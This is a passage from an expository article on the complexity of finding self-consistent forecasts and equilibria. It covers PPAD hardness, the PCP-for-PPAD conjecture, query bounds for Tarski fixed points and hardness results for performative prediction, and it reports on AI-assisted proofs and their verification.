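As the number of players grows, the guaranteed error approaches 1, which is worthless because no forecast has an error above 1. A result by Deng and colleagues (2026) suggests this is unavoidable. Assuming the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, they prove that for any constant error below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which the search requires quasi-polynomial time. That number grows as the error approaches 1.

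Their proof turns a game G that is hard at a small error into a larger game H that is hard at a large one. Each player of H chooses a sequence of strategy combinations from G, one for each of several rounds. In every round, a filter reduces the weight of combinations that would earn low payoffs in G, leaving a fixed fraction of the total weight. A player of H gets 1 if the filter never reduces the weight of their sequence, and 0 otherwise. The average payoff is therefore tiny. If 90% of the weight survives each round, for example, the average after 50 rounds is at most about 0.5%.

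If the players' mixes in H reveal no approximate equilibrium of G in any round, many of the combinations they choose are clearly worse than the best one. A player who switched to the best combination in every round would almost certainly survive the filter and get a payoff close to 1. Every player could therefore gain nearly 1, so the forecast for H would have an error of nearly 1. Any forecast with a smaller error must reveal an approximate equilibrium of G. Generative AI tools helped to find and simplify this proof.

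### Hardness when some figures may be wrong

A "mostly right" forecast, in which a small share of the figures can miss by any amount, is a weaker goal than any of those above. Even this goal can be hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in 2016, is true. In its basic form, the conjecture is that for some constants ε and δ above 0, it is PPAD-hard to solve a generalized circuit when each gate can be off by ε and a share δ of the gates can fail completely. Anagnostides and colleagues use a version in which each node is an input at most twice.

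The name refers to the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem, which implies that it is NP-hard to tell a formula whose clauses can all be true together from one in which every assignment breaks at least a fixed share of them. If the conjecture holds, some search problems in PPAD would likewise stay hard even when a solution may fail a small share of their conditions.

If the conjecture is true, letting a few figures miss doesn't necessarily make the others easy to find. Forecasts with a small average gap would also be hard to find. If the conjecture held with an error of ten points and a failure share of 1%, a forecast with an average gap of at most 0.1 points would solve the hard problem, because no more than 1% of its figures could miss by over ten points.

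The conjecture can allow at most a fifth of the gates to fail, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that, for any constant ε, the search is easy above that fraction. One of their methods violates about a quarter of the gates that depend on two other nodes. This breaks the circuit into small clusters of mutually dependent nodes, and an exhaustive search solves each cluster in turn. Another method violates only gates that depend on at most one node. If a fifth of the gates depend on at most one node, both methods violate a fifth of all gates. For any other proportion, one of the methods violates less than a fifth. For Pure-Circuit, if each node feeds exactly one gate, the corresponding limit is an eighth.

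### Equivalent forms of the conjecture

The conjecture has several equivalent forms, though the values of ε and δ can differ between them. One replaces generalized circuits with Pure-Circuit. Another concerns polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs. In this form, the conjecture is that finding a forecast is hard even if a small share of the players are allowed to gain a lot by deviating from it.

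The fourth form is about prices, and its definition does not involve failure. In a Fisher market, buyers spend fixed budgets on goods, and equilibrium prices make demand for each good equal supply. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, let each buyer's purchases be worth slightly less than the best the buyer could afford. They prove that, for some constant shortfall, finding such an equilibrium in a broad class of these markets is PPAD-hard if and only if the conjecture is true. When each buyer accepts half of the best possible value, a known polynomial-time method finds an equilibrium by choosing the allocation that maximises the product of the buyers' utilities.

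This equivalence answers the criticism that results assuming the conjecture might not need it. Babichenko and colleagues had hoped to use the conjecture to prove the lower bound for two-player games, but Rubinstein found a proof that didn't need it. Deligkas and colleagues show that their result for markets does need the conjecture. They acknowledge a second criticism, that the conjecture might be false.

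### The sampling algorithm at smaller errors

The sampling method takes time N^(log N/ε²), up to constants in the exponent, where N is the number of strategies per player and ε is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance quadruples the exponent. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (September 2026) proves that no algorithm can do much better if the conjecture and the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD both hold. The result covers every tolerance that shrinks towards zero more slowly than 1/√N.

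The standard way to prove such bounds is birthday repetition. Suppose a polymatrix game has 10,000 players on each of two sides, with two strategies each and at most three neighbours on the other side. The new game has two players, one for each side. Each chooses one of their side's 100 blocks of 100 players and a strategy for everyone in it. Two blocks from opposite sides contain up to three pairs of neighbours on average, which is enough for the new players' payoffs to reflect the original game. Each new player has N = 100 × 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, or about 2¹⁰⁷. If solving the original game takes time 2^10,000, solving the new one takes about N⁹⁴, which is close to N^(log₂ N).

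For a small tolerance, blocks of equal size give an exponent proportional only to 1/ε. The new proof gives one player a few large blocks and the other many small ones. Listing every combination of strategies for a large block would make the game far too big, so the player chooses from a much shorter list. Mixtures from this list can still represent every forecast for the block, on a reduced scale. This construction raises the exponent to 1/ε². GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, generated the results.

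Birthday repetition also explains why the size of a reduction matters. The original conjecture requires a quasilinear reduction, in which the new circuit is longer than the old one only by logarithmic factors. If the reduction squared the length, an END-OF-LINE instance of length 100 would produce the game with 10,000 players on each side. The hypothesis would then imply only that solving it takes time 2¹⁰⁰, which is less than the number of strategies in the two-player game, so the lower bound would be trivial.

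### OpenAI's announced proof

In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, written by its models, of the stronger, quasilinear form of the conjecture. If the proof is correct, the hardness results for mostly right forecasts and for Fisher markets no longer need to assume the conjecture, though they still assume that PPAD is hard. The same is true of a result in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* that extends the paper's hardness result for dormitory lotteries to a constant error.

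Researchers in the field have not yet relied on the proof and still state the constant-error result conditionally. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos wrote in October 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had independently verified the manuscript. Nobody appears to have published an independent confirmation or refutation by late November.

OpenAI's other manuscripts give reasons for both confidence and caution. The company published 722 of them on 6 October, and *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) notes that none had been peer reviewed. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets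 a computer check every step.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a check of eleven OpenAI preprints on other problems, which found a significant mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. The conjecture could be true even if the manuscript contained errors of this kind, but a result that relies on the manuscript needs its argument to be sound.

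### The accuracy levels compared

In the table, "hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD. "ETH for PPAD" is the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD.

| Error allowed | Problem and measure of error | Result | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially small | Response map given by a circuit, two or more free numbers; largest gap | Hard | None |
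| Inverse-polynomial | Response map with a fixed number of figures and fixed L; largest gap | Polynomial time | None |
| Inverse-polynomial | Two-player games; largest gain from deviating | Hard | None |
| Any constant below 1/2 | Response maps with many figures and L = 2/(1 − 2ε); largest gap | Hard; 50% for everything achieves 1/2 | None |
| Constant | Generalized circuits; error on each gate | Hard below 1/6, polynomial time from 1/6 | None |
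| Some small constant | Two-player games; largest gain | About n^(log n) time is enough, and necessary | ETH for PPAD, for the lower bound |
| Any constant above 0.30954 | Two-player games; largest gain | Polynomial time | None |
| Any constant below 1 | Games with a large enough fixed number of players; largest gain | No polynomial-time algorithm | ETH for PPAD |
| Some small constant, with a small share of failures | Generalized circuits; error on each remaining gate | Hard | PCP-for-PPAD |
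| Any constant, with over 1/5 failures | Generalized circuits; error on each remaining gate | Polynomial time | None |

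## How many trial forecasts a search needs

A forecaster who cannot see how the response map works can only test forecasts on it. Each test takes computing time if the forecaster has a simulator. Otherwise, the forecaster has to publish each trial forecast and wait a day or more for the result, and the forecast misleads everyone who acts on it.

Repeatedly halving the search range takes few tests when the forecast is a single quantity, but testing every point on a grid quickly becomes infeasible as the number of quantities grows. A forecast of 20 linked quantities with 100 possible values each has 10^40 possible versions, and a simulator testing a billion per second would need about 3 × 10^23 years to test them all.

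### Cutting the grid with walls

The door-counting argument behind Sperner's lemma gives a faster method. Suppose the city that forecasts shares for the bridge, the tunnel and the ferry uses a triangular grid with 1,024 steps along each side and 525,825 points in total. It tests every point on the sides and on one grid line that cuts the triangle in two, then counts the doors, the edges between a red and a green point, around each part. A region contains a three-coloured triangle if the number of doors around it is odd. The number is odd for the whole triangle, and each door on the cut is counted once for each part, so exactly one part has an odd number.

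The city keeps that part and cuts it again. The cuts get shorter as the part shrinks, so the whole search takes at most about 6,000 tests.

With d free numbers and n steps in each, a cut contains about n^(d−1) points. Teng's *Paths Beyond Local Search* gives an upper limit of 7n^(d−1) total tests for a grid version of the problem. For the 20 quantities at 100 steps each, this is 7 × 10^38 tests, only about one-fourteenth of the full grid.

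### The hidden path

In *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* (1989), Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved that no method that relies on testing forecasts can avoid this kind of growth. When L is above 1, the worst-case number of tests grows in proportion to L/ε for two figures, and at least as fast as (L/ε)^(d−2) for d figures when d is three or more. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng later raised the exponent to d − 1, which matches the growth rate of the method of cutting with walls. With three figures, a forecast that is ten times as accurate therefore takes about 100 times as many tests in the worst case.

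Like the maps built from END-OF-LINE, the response maps in these proofs have a small gap only at the end of a thin tube. Here, though, an imaginary opponent draws the tube while answering the forecaster's queries. Each query reveals only that the tube avoids that spot or, if the spot is inside the tube, where the tube goes next. The opponent can keep extending the tube into untested parts of the cube, so to trap its end the forecaster has to test a whole wall of about n^(d−1) points, where n is proportional to L/ε.

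Choosing tests at random helps less against such an opponent than it does in a related problem, finding a local peak in a landscape, which is a point higher than all its neighbours. In 1983 David Aldous showed that, for d quantities with n values each, it is enough to test about √d × n^(d/2) random points and then climb from the highest one. For 20 quantities with 100 values each, this takes about 4.5 × 10^20 tests. The method works because height measures progress, so the highest of many random points is probably close to the end of its climb.

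A random test may land on a path to a consistent forecast, but it does not show how much of the path remains. Teng proves that a random search needs at least (n/c^d)^(d−1) tests on average in the worst case, for some constant c and large enough n.

Teng's bound is informative only if n is larger than c^d, so it does not cover forecasts with many figures and a modest tolerance. For that case, Yakov Babichenko proved in 2014 that randomized searches need exponentially many tests in d, even if L and ε are fixed. In *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025), Attias, Dagan and colleagues use Rubinstein's work to derive a similar bound for forecasts in a ball of radius 1, with the gap measured as straight-line distance. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1989 result to the retraining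 of predictive models.

These bounds don't depend on any unproven assumption, and they hold even if the forecaster has unlimited computing power between tests. But they don't apply to a forecaster who can read the circuit for f.

Conversely, a search that needs few tests may still take a long time to compute. For contractions, a polynomial number of tests is enough under several measures of distance, even if L is extremely close to 1. But Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) note in *The Mystery Deepens* that the known methods run in polynomial time only for straight-line distance.

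### Following a path

Many practical methods follow a path from a known starting point, as the Lemke–Howson algorithm does in two-player games. It allows one exception to the rule that players use only best replies, and then works to remove it. In matching pennies, suppose the exception is that Row may play Heads even when it is not a best reply:

1. Row plays Heads for certain. Column's best reply is Tails, so Column plays Tails.
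2. Row's best reply is now Tails. Row moves probability from Heads to Tails until Column is indifferent, which happens at one half.
3. Column can now use Heads as well, and moves probability from Tails to Heads until Heads is a best reply for Row, which also happens at one half.

Row's Heads no longer needs an exception, so the players have reached the equilibrium. A small adjustment to the payoffs removes any ties. Each step then has only one possible successor and one possible predecessor, so the path must end for the same reason as the walk through Sperner's rooms.

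Herbert Scarf applied this idea to continuous response maps in the 1960s, and Harold Kuhn recast his algorithm as that walk. The forecaster tests only the corners of the rooms on the walk, so the search is quick if the walk is short. Scarf guessed that the typical number of steps would be polynomial in the number of variables. Attias and colleagues say such methods are still widely used when the dimension is small.

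Scarf's algorithm works by testing forecasts, so Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis's bound applies to it, and its path can be exponentially long. The Lemke–Howson algorithm can also take exponentially many steps, and Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games where it does so whichever strategy is the exception.

Stopping early on a long path gives nothing useful. Teng tells a story about two new employees who each run an algorithm for a million steps. One uses the simplex method to improve a business plan, and the plan ends up 10% better. The other runs Lemke–Howson on a game and still has no equilibrium. Similarly, if the city stops halfway through its walk, it has a small triangle with red and green corners. Near those corners, the bridge's and tunnel's shares aren't far above their forecasts, but the ferry's may be.

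### Changing the response map gradually

Another path-following method, called homotopy, starts from a simple response map with a known fixed point and gradually mixes in the real one. In the earlier bank example, the only consistent forecast is 100%. Suppose a share t of the bank's lenders react to the forecast, and 20% of the others withdraw regardless of it. The combined outcome is 0.2(1 − t) + t f(x). When t = 0, the consistent forecast is 20%, and the method follows it as t changes.

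| Stage | Share of lenders who react (t) | Consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 20% |
| Path turns back | 0.917 | 32% |
| Path turns forward again | 0.610 | 69% |
| End | 1 | 100% |

The path passes t = 0.8 three times, at forecasts of about 26%, 47% and 84%. A forecaster who only increased t would lose the path at t = 0.917, where the nearest consistent forecast jumps from 32% to 93%. The homotopy method avoids this by following the path itself. At each step it moves a short distance in the path's current direction, then corrects the small error this causes. It needs the slopes of the response map as well as its values.

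In this example the path has only two turns, but in general it may be exponentially long or bend so sharply that the method has to take tiny steps.

### Slightly perturbed response maps

These worst cases may depend on details that a small random change would destroy. Smoothed analysis tests this by letting an adversary choose the problem, perturbing it at random, and measuring the average number of trial forecasts needed. Attias and colleagues use it to show that a grid search needs far fewer trial forecasts if the forecaster refines the grid only where necessary.

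Suppose the city forecasts traffic on two bridges with L = 2.5, and a random shift affects the traffic on each. The shift does not depend on the forecast and is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range ten percentage points wide. The city divides the possible forecasts into squares that extend a distance r from their centres in each direction. A square can contain a consistent forecast only if the gap at its centre is at most (1 + L)r, so the city tests every centre and discards the squares with larger gaps. It then divides each remaining square into four and repeats.

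Without the random shift, many squares might survive round after round. With it, a square survives only if both outcomes land within 3.5r of the centre, which has probability at most (7r/0.1)², or 4,900r². There are 1/(4r²) squares of this size, so at most 1,225 survive on average, however small r is.

Each round therefore takes at most about 4,900 tests on average, and each further decimal digit of accuracy adds about 16,000. On a full grid, each further digit would multiply the number of tests by 100. If L and the spread of the random shift are fixed, the expected time is log(1/ε) × 2^O(d), where 2^O(d) means at most exponential in d. A full grid takes (1/ε)^O(d).

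Forecasts with many figures remain hard. For 20 quantities, the same calculation allows about 8 × 10^30 surviving cells, and Attias and colleagues prove that the exponential dependence on d is unavoidable even with random perturbations. Adding the random shift on purpose wouldn't help the forecaster. The shift could not be much larger than ε if the answer is to stay valid for the real response map, so the number of trial forecasts needed would return to (1/ε)^O(d).

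Attias and colleagues also show that, for smooth response maps, random perturbation probably keeps the homotopy path from bending too sharply or growing longer than 2^O(d). To their knowledge, this is the first explicit running-time guarantee for a method of this kind on general smooth maps.

### Responses that reinforce the forecast

A search needs far fewer tests if the response map is monotone, meaning that raising any figure in the forecast never lowers any outcome. A closely related condition in economics is strategic complementarity, in which higher actions by others make higher actions more attractive (Liu and Wang, 2026, *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds*).

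Bank runs fit this condition if fear spreads from bank to bank, but not if people move their money from one bank in the forecast to another. Messaging service adoption also fits, because people are more likely to join if they expect others to. Traffic congestion does not, because forecasting more traffic on a bridge reduces the traffic there.

Some cases with both positive and negative effects can be restated so that every effect is positive. Suppose two services compete for users, so a higher forecast for one increases its own adoption and reduces the other's. If the forecaster replaces the second service's figure with the share of people who will not adopt it, every effect becomes positive. This fails with three rivals, because at least two of them must be described in the same way, and a higher forecast for one of those two still reduces the other's figure.

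If raising the forecast never lowers the outcome, Tarski's theorem guarantees a consistent forecast even when outcomes jump. When the forecast is a single number, the outcome would have to jump downwards to skip the point where the two are equal, which this condition rules out.

On a grid, repeated re-forecasting proves the theorem. The first forecast is the lowest possible one, and each later forecast is the outcome of the one before. The first outcome cannot be lower than the first forecast and, because the response is monotone, no later outcome can be lower than its forecast. Each round therefore raises at least one figure by at least one step until a forecast comes true. With d figures and N possible values for each, this takes at most d(N − 1) tests.

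For 20 quantities with 100 possible values each, the search needs at most 1,980 trial forecasts, compared with 10^40 for the full grid. Rounding each outcome to the nearest grid value keeps the response monotone, so the final forecast is off by at most about half a percentage point, however sharply people react. A simulator could run these trials quickly, but publishing 1,980 forecasts at one per day would take more than five years.

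Re-forecasting becomes slow when the grid is very fine. If 20 banks each have £1 billion in deposits and the forecast is to the nearest pound, re-forecasting could take 20 billion tests.

### A search with two banks

Halving can speed up the search. Suppose banks A and B share many depositors, and a newspaper forecasts that a% of A's depositors and b% of B's will withdraw. The outcomes, rounded to whole percentages and never above 100, are:

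- for A, 6 + 0.5a + 0.3b, plus 15 if b is at least 50
- for B, 4 + 0.4a + 0.4b, plus 20 if a is at least 60.

*Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* describes the method, which fixes *a* at the middle of its range and uses halving to find a value of *b* that comes true for that *a*. If the outcome for A is below *a*, the search continues with lower forecasts for both banks, and if it is above *a*, the search continues with higher ones.

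| Round | a | Matching b | Tests used | Outcome for A | Range left for a | Range left for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 6 | 43 | 0 to 43 | 0 to 40 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 4 | 24 | 24 to 43 | 22 to 40 |
| 3 | 34 | 29 | 3 | 32 | 24 to 32 | 22 to 29 |
| 4 | 28 | 26 | 1 | 28 | found | found |

In the first round, the forecast (50, 40) leads to the outcome (43, 40). Because the response is monotone, any forecast that is no higher than (50, 40) in either figure leads to an outcome no higher than (43, 40). The response map therefore maps the region up to (43, 40) into itself, and Tarski's theorem guarantees a consistent forecast there. One test can thus reduce the search to a fifth of the grid, whereas for a general response map it rules out only a small neighbourhood.

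The search takes 14 tests, and it never needs more than 49 on this grid. It finds one of several consistent forecasts. Re-forecasting from zero leads to another, (25, 23), and a forecast that everyone will withdraw from both banks is also consistent.

A bank supervisor would probably prefer the lowest consistent forecast, but it can be much harder to find than just any consistent one. Even when the forecast is a single figure and the outcome is always either the forecast itself or the next value up, the forecaster may have to test every value to be sure of the lowest consistent forecast. If the forecaster has the circuit instead, the problem is NP-hard, because each forecast can represent one assignment of true and false to a formula's variables and come true only if that assignment satisfies the formula.

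### How the number of tests grows

With d figures, the halving method takes about (log N)^d tests, where log N is the number of halvings that reduce N values to one. It can stop each inner search early. In the first round above, the fourth test was the forecast (50, 42), which leads to (44, 41). Both outcomes are below the forecast, so there must be a consistent forecast in the region up to (44, 41), and the remaining two tests were unnecessary.

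For forecasts of two figures, this shortcut does not reduce the exponent of log N. In the hardest cases, a hidden staircase runs from the lowest forecast to the highest, and the consistent forecast is somewhere on it. Testing a forecast off the staircase shows only which side of the staircase it is on, while testing one on the staircase shows whether the consistent forecast is higher or lower. Finding a point on the staircase takes about log N tests, and the search needs about log N such points, so about (log N)² tests are necessary, even for randomized searches.

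The shortcut helps a great deal when there are more figures. John Fearnley, Dömötör Pálvölgyi and Rahul Savani showed that (log N)² tests are also enough for three figures, and Chen, Li and Yannakakis extended this to four. *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gives a method for any number of figures. It repeatedly reduces the problem to one with less than half as many figures, so the power of log N grows only with the logarithm of d.

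*The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard* (Zólomy, 2026) gives the strongest lower bounds for methods that do not use randomness. Together, these bounds and the new method give the following powers of log N.

| Figures in the forecast | Power that is enough | Power known to be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 to 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 to 17 | 4 | 3 |
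| 18 to 22 | 4 | 4 |

These powers leave out a factor that depends on d. In the new method's guarantee, that factor is 5^d, or about 10^14 for a forecast of 20 figures, so simple re-forecasting has a far better guarantee on a grid with 100 values.

Liu and Wang's lower bound starts with a search for an unknown threshold, which takes about log N comparisons. Their construction then hides the result of each comparison at the consistent forecast of a smaller problem, so the forecaster has to solve one of these problems for every comparison. Each repetition of the construction raises the power of log N by one, so no single power is enough for every number of figures.

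Chen, Li and colleagues also prove that no method, even a randomized one, can always succeed with a number of tests polynomial in both d and log N. *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for quantum computers. All the lower bounds above the second power are in preprints from October 2026, and Zólomy notes that several come from AI-assisted proofs. However, Liu and Wang proved the third-power bound independently of Chen, Li and colleagues, which makes an error in that result less likely.

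## Predictive models that shift their own data

A forecaster who uses machine learning fits a model to past data, acts on its predictions, and refits it when new data arrive. If the predictions change people's behaviour, the new data depend on the model, so the forecaster has to look for a model that is still the best one after people have reacted to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) formalised this problem. One of its examples is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default.

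### Stable and optimal models

Suppose the bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, A and B, and predicts the share of each group that will miss a payment. If the predictions had no effect, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would miss one. But the bank adjusts its interest rates to the predictions, so the share of group A that misses a payment rises by 0.3 percentage points for each point its prediction is above 50%, and the share of group B falls by 0.3 points for each point its prediction is below 50%. This is a version of a biased-coin problem that Perdomo and colleagues use to illustrate their definitions.

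If the bank first predicts that 60% of group A will miss a payment, 63% do. The bank refits its model to the new data and predicts 63%, but then 63.9% miss one. Further rounds approach 64.3%, the only prediction that comes true.

In general, a model is a list of parameters, x, and using it produces data with some distribution D(x). Retraining replaces x with G(x), the model with the smallest average loss (a measure of prediction error) on that data. A model is performatively stable if G(x) = x, meaning it is the best model for the data its own use generates. Stable models are therefore the fixed points of the retraining map G, which takes the place of the response map.

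A stable model doesn't necessarily have the smallest possible error, because retraining treats the data as given. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error after accounting for how its own predictions change the data. If the bank measures error by the average squared difference between its prediction and what each borrower does, the optimal model predicts 75% for group A and 25% for group B. The actual shares are then 67.5% and 32.5%, so each prediction is off by 7.5 percentage points. The average squared error is still lower, at 0.225 compared with about 0.230 for the stable model, because the more extreme predictions push each group further from an even split and make individual borrowers easier to predict. A bank that wanted only to minimise its error would publish predictions it knew to be wrong, and more members of group A would miss payments as a result.

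Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss has enough curvature and the data do not shift too much in response to the model.

### The strength of the feedback

Whether retraining converges depends on a number called ρ, which combines three properties of the problem:

ρ = Lβ/α.

- L measures how strongly the data react. It is the most that the distribution of the data shifts per unit of change in the parameters. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that data points have to move to turn one into the other.
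- β measures how strongly the loss reacts to the data. It is the most that the slope of the loss changes when a data point changes by one unit.
- α is the least curvature of the loss. If α is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, so a small change in the data cannot move the minimum far.

In the bank example, L is 0.3 and both β and α are 2, so ρ is 0.3. In the bridge example, the model is a single number, and we can take the loss to be half the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Then α and β are both 1, so ρ equals the response map's L, 2.5. Retraining this model is the same as re-forecasting, which never converges.

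Retraining converges if ρ is below 1. If two models are a distance r apart, the data they generate differ by at most Lr. Retraining the first model gives the model with the smallest loss on the first model's data, so the slope of that loss is zero there, unless the parameters have reached a limit, a case the proof also covers. On the second model's data, the slope at the same point is at most βLr. Because the slope changes by at least α per unit of distance, the minimum for the second model's data is at most βLr/α away, which is ρr. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ, so G is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point.

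The number of rounds grows quickly as ρ approaches 1. Reducing the distance to the stable model by a factor of a million takes 12 rounds if ρ is 0.3, but it can take about 13,800 if ρ is 0.999.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not smooth, if it lacks this minimum curvature, or if the data change too much in response to the model. Anagnostides and colleagues, in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, give an example with ρ equal to 1. The loss is half the squared distance between the model x and the data, and the data always equal −x. If the first model is 1, retraining gives −1, then 1 again, and so on forever. Averaging two successive models gives the stable model, 0, so the failure of retraining doesn't show that stable models are hard to find.

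One remedy is to make α larger through regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss. A large enough penalty brings ρ below 1 but changes the problem. For example, if the city adds 1.6 times half the squared forecast to its loss, ρ falls from 2.5 to about 0.96, and retraining converges to a forecast of 28.9% for the bridge, although about 75% of drivers then use it.

### Hiding a hard problem just above ρ = 1

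Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether a better method than retraining could find stable models when ρ is above 1. They use the loss from the last example, half the squared distance between the model x and the data, and suppose the data all equal g(x) for some map g. The best model is then g(x), so retraining turns x into g(x), and a stable model is a fixed point of g. Since α and β are both 1, ρ equals L, the Lipschitz constant of g. The same holds if the data are random with mean g(x), so noise does not make the problem easier.

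Finding stable models is therefore at least as hard as finding fixed points, which is PPAD-hard for general maps. The known hard maps react strongly, however, so this alone would not show what happens when ρ is 1.01. To cover that case, Anagnostides and colleagues weaken the reaction without changing the fixed points. Given any hard map T, they define

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x),

where λ is a small number. This is the same kind of damping that makes the bridge forecasts converge when the city moves only halfway towards each predicted outcome. The difference between g(x) and x is exactly λ times the difference between T(x) and x, so a gap of ε under g means a gap of ε/λ under T.

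Suppose that T has a Lipschitz constant of 3, and that finding a model with a gap of at most 0.1 under T is hard. Let g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x) be the damped version of T. With λ = 0.01, the Lipschitz constant of g is at most 0.99 + 0.03 = 1.02. A model with a gap of 0.001 under g has a gap of 0.1 under T, so finding one is just as hard. Damping makes the feedback look weaker, but the forecaster has to reach a gap 100 times smaller.

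Their main theorem gives explicit constants. It defines a model to be ε-stable if no permitted change to its parameters would reduce the loss on its own data by more than ε, estimating the reduction from the slope of the loss at that model. Finding an ε-stable model is PPAD-hard even when

ρ ≤ 1 + ε/ε′, where ε′ is about 0.0147.

For ε = 0.001, the problem is hard even in some cases where ρ is at most about 1.068. It is also in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete.

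### Why linear reactions are enough

The theorem holds even when g(x), which describes how the data react to the model, is just a weighted sum of the parameters plus a constant. The proof uses a variational inequality. In this problem, a rule F attaches an arrow to each point of a set, and the task is to find a point from which no move within the set goes against the arrow by more than a given tolerance. On the range from 0 to 1, for example, an exact solution is a point where the arrow has length zero, the point 0 if the arrow there points up, or the point 1 if the arrow there points down. Stability is a condition of this kind, with the slope of the loss as the arrow.

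The proof starts from the variational inequality for F(x) = Ax + b, where each parameter lies between 0 and 1 and the matrix A never lengthens a vector. Earlier work shows that solving this inequality to within a tolerance ε′ is PPAD-hard, where the value of ε′ comes from the Pure-Circuit problem described above. Anagnostides and colleagues let the data react according to g(x) = x − λF(x), with λ = ε/ε′. The slope of the loss at x is then λF(x), so an ε-stable model solves the original problem to within ε/λ = ε′. Because A never lengthens a vector, ρ is at most 1 + λ.

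Finding a stable model is hard because the parameters are limited to the range from 0 to 1. In a stable model, each parameter can be at 0, at 1 or in between. If we knew which case applied to each, we could find the remaining values efficiently by solving linear equations, but 50 parameters allow about 7 × 10²³ combinations. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is hard for a similar reason.

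### How sharp the transition is

Anagnostides and colleagues call this result a sharp phase transition, because finding a stable model is easy when ρ is below 1 and can be hard as soon as it is above 1. But the accuracy has to tighten along with ρ. The theorem gives the following limits:

| Required accuracy (ε) | Hard cases exist with ρ at most |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.68 |
| 0.001 | 1.068 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0068 |
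| 0.000001 | 1.000068 |

The theorem does not show that the search is hard when ρ is 1.0068 and an accuracy of 0.001 is enough. So a bank whose feedback grows from 0.99 to 1.01 may still be able to find a useful model.

If T maps parameters between 0 and 1 to parameters between 0 and 1, it changes each parameter by at most 1, so the damped map g changes each by at most λ. With λ = 0.01, every model is within one percentage point of its outcome in every parameter, so a forecaster who accepts that error can publish any model. Reducing the error further, for example to 0.1 points, may be as hard as any problem in PPAD.

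### Mixing in the starting model

Halpern iteration, a method from 1967, works on the easy side of the transition. Each round retrains the current model, then takes a weighted average of the result and the first model, with the first model's weight shrinking over the rounds. If ρ is at most 1, the gap after k rounds is at most proportional to 1/k, however close ρ is to 1. *Minimax-optimal Halpern iterations for Lipschitz maps* (2026) works out which weights give the best guarantee when ρ is below, at or above 1.

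Diakonikolas (2025), in *Pushing the Complexity Boundaries of Fixed-Point Equations*, found that keeping the weight on the first model fixed extends the method to values of ρ slightly above 1. The first model then never drops out, so the method does not converge to the stable model, but it can still be enough for a forecaster who only wants a small gap. In the example where the data always equal −x, starting from 1 with a fixed weight of 0.01 leads to a model of about 0.005 instead of 0, with a gap of about 0.01.

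The reason it works takes a few lines. Let w be the fixed weight and x₀ the first model, so each round replaces x with wx₀ + (1 − w)G(x). This step multiplies the distance between any two models by at most (1 − w)ρ. If that number is below 1, the step is a contraction, even though G is not, and the method converges to a model x with

x = wx₀ + (1 − w)G(x).

Rearranging gives

G(x) − x = (w/(1 − w)) × (x − x₀).

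If D is the largest distance between any two permitted models, the gap at x is at most wD/(1 − w). To keep the gap at or below ε, the forecaster can choose w so that w/(1 − w) = ε/D. Then 1 − w equals 1/(1 + ε/D), so the step is a contraction exactly when ρ is below 1 + ε/D.

In practice the forecaster aims for a slightly smaller final gap so that the method can stop after finitely many rounds. If D is 1, ρ is 1.004 and a gap of 0.01 is acceptable, Diakonikolas's bound gives about 1,400 rounds. The number of rounds is roughly proportional to 1/ε if ρ is not too close to the limit.

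For a larger ρ, the same method reaches a gap only slightly above (ρ − 1)D. The difficulty of the search therefore depends on the ratio of the required accuracy ε to ρ − 1. If the ratio is above D, the number of rounds is at most polynomial in 1/ε. If it is below about 0.0147, the search can be hard. Both limits on ρ move towards 1 in proportion to ε, so Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that only the constants can be improved. But the constants can be far apart, because D depends on the number of parameters. With 100 parameters between 0 and 1 and straight-line distance, D is 10. For ε = 0.001, fixed-weight Halpern iteration then works only up to a ρ of 1.0001, while the hardness theorem applies only above about 1.068. The two results also measure accuracy differently, one by the gap and the other by the possible reduction in loss, and converting between them adds factors that depend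 on D.

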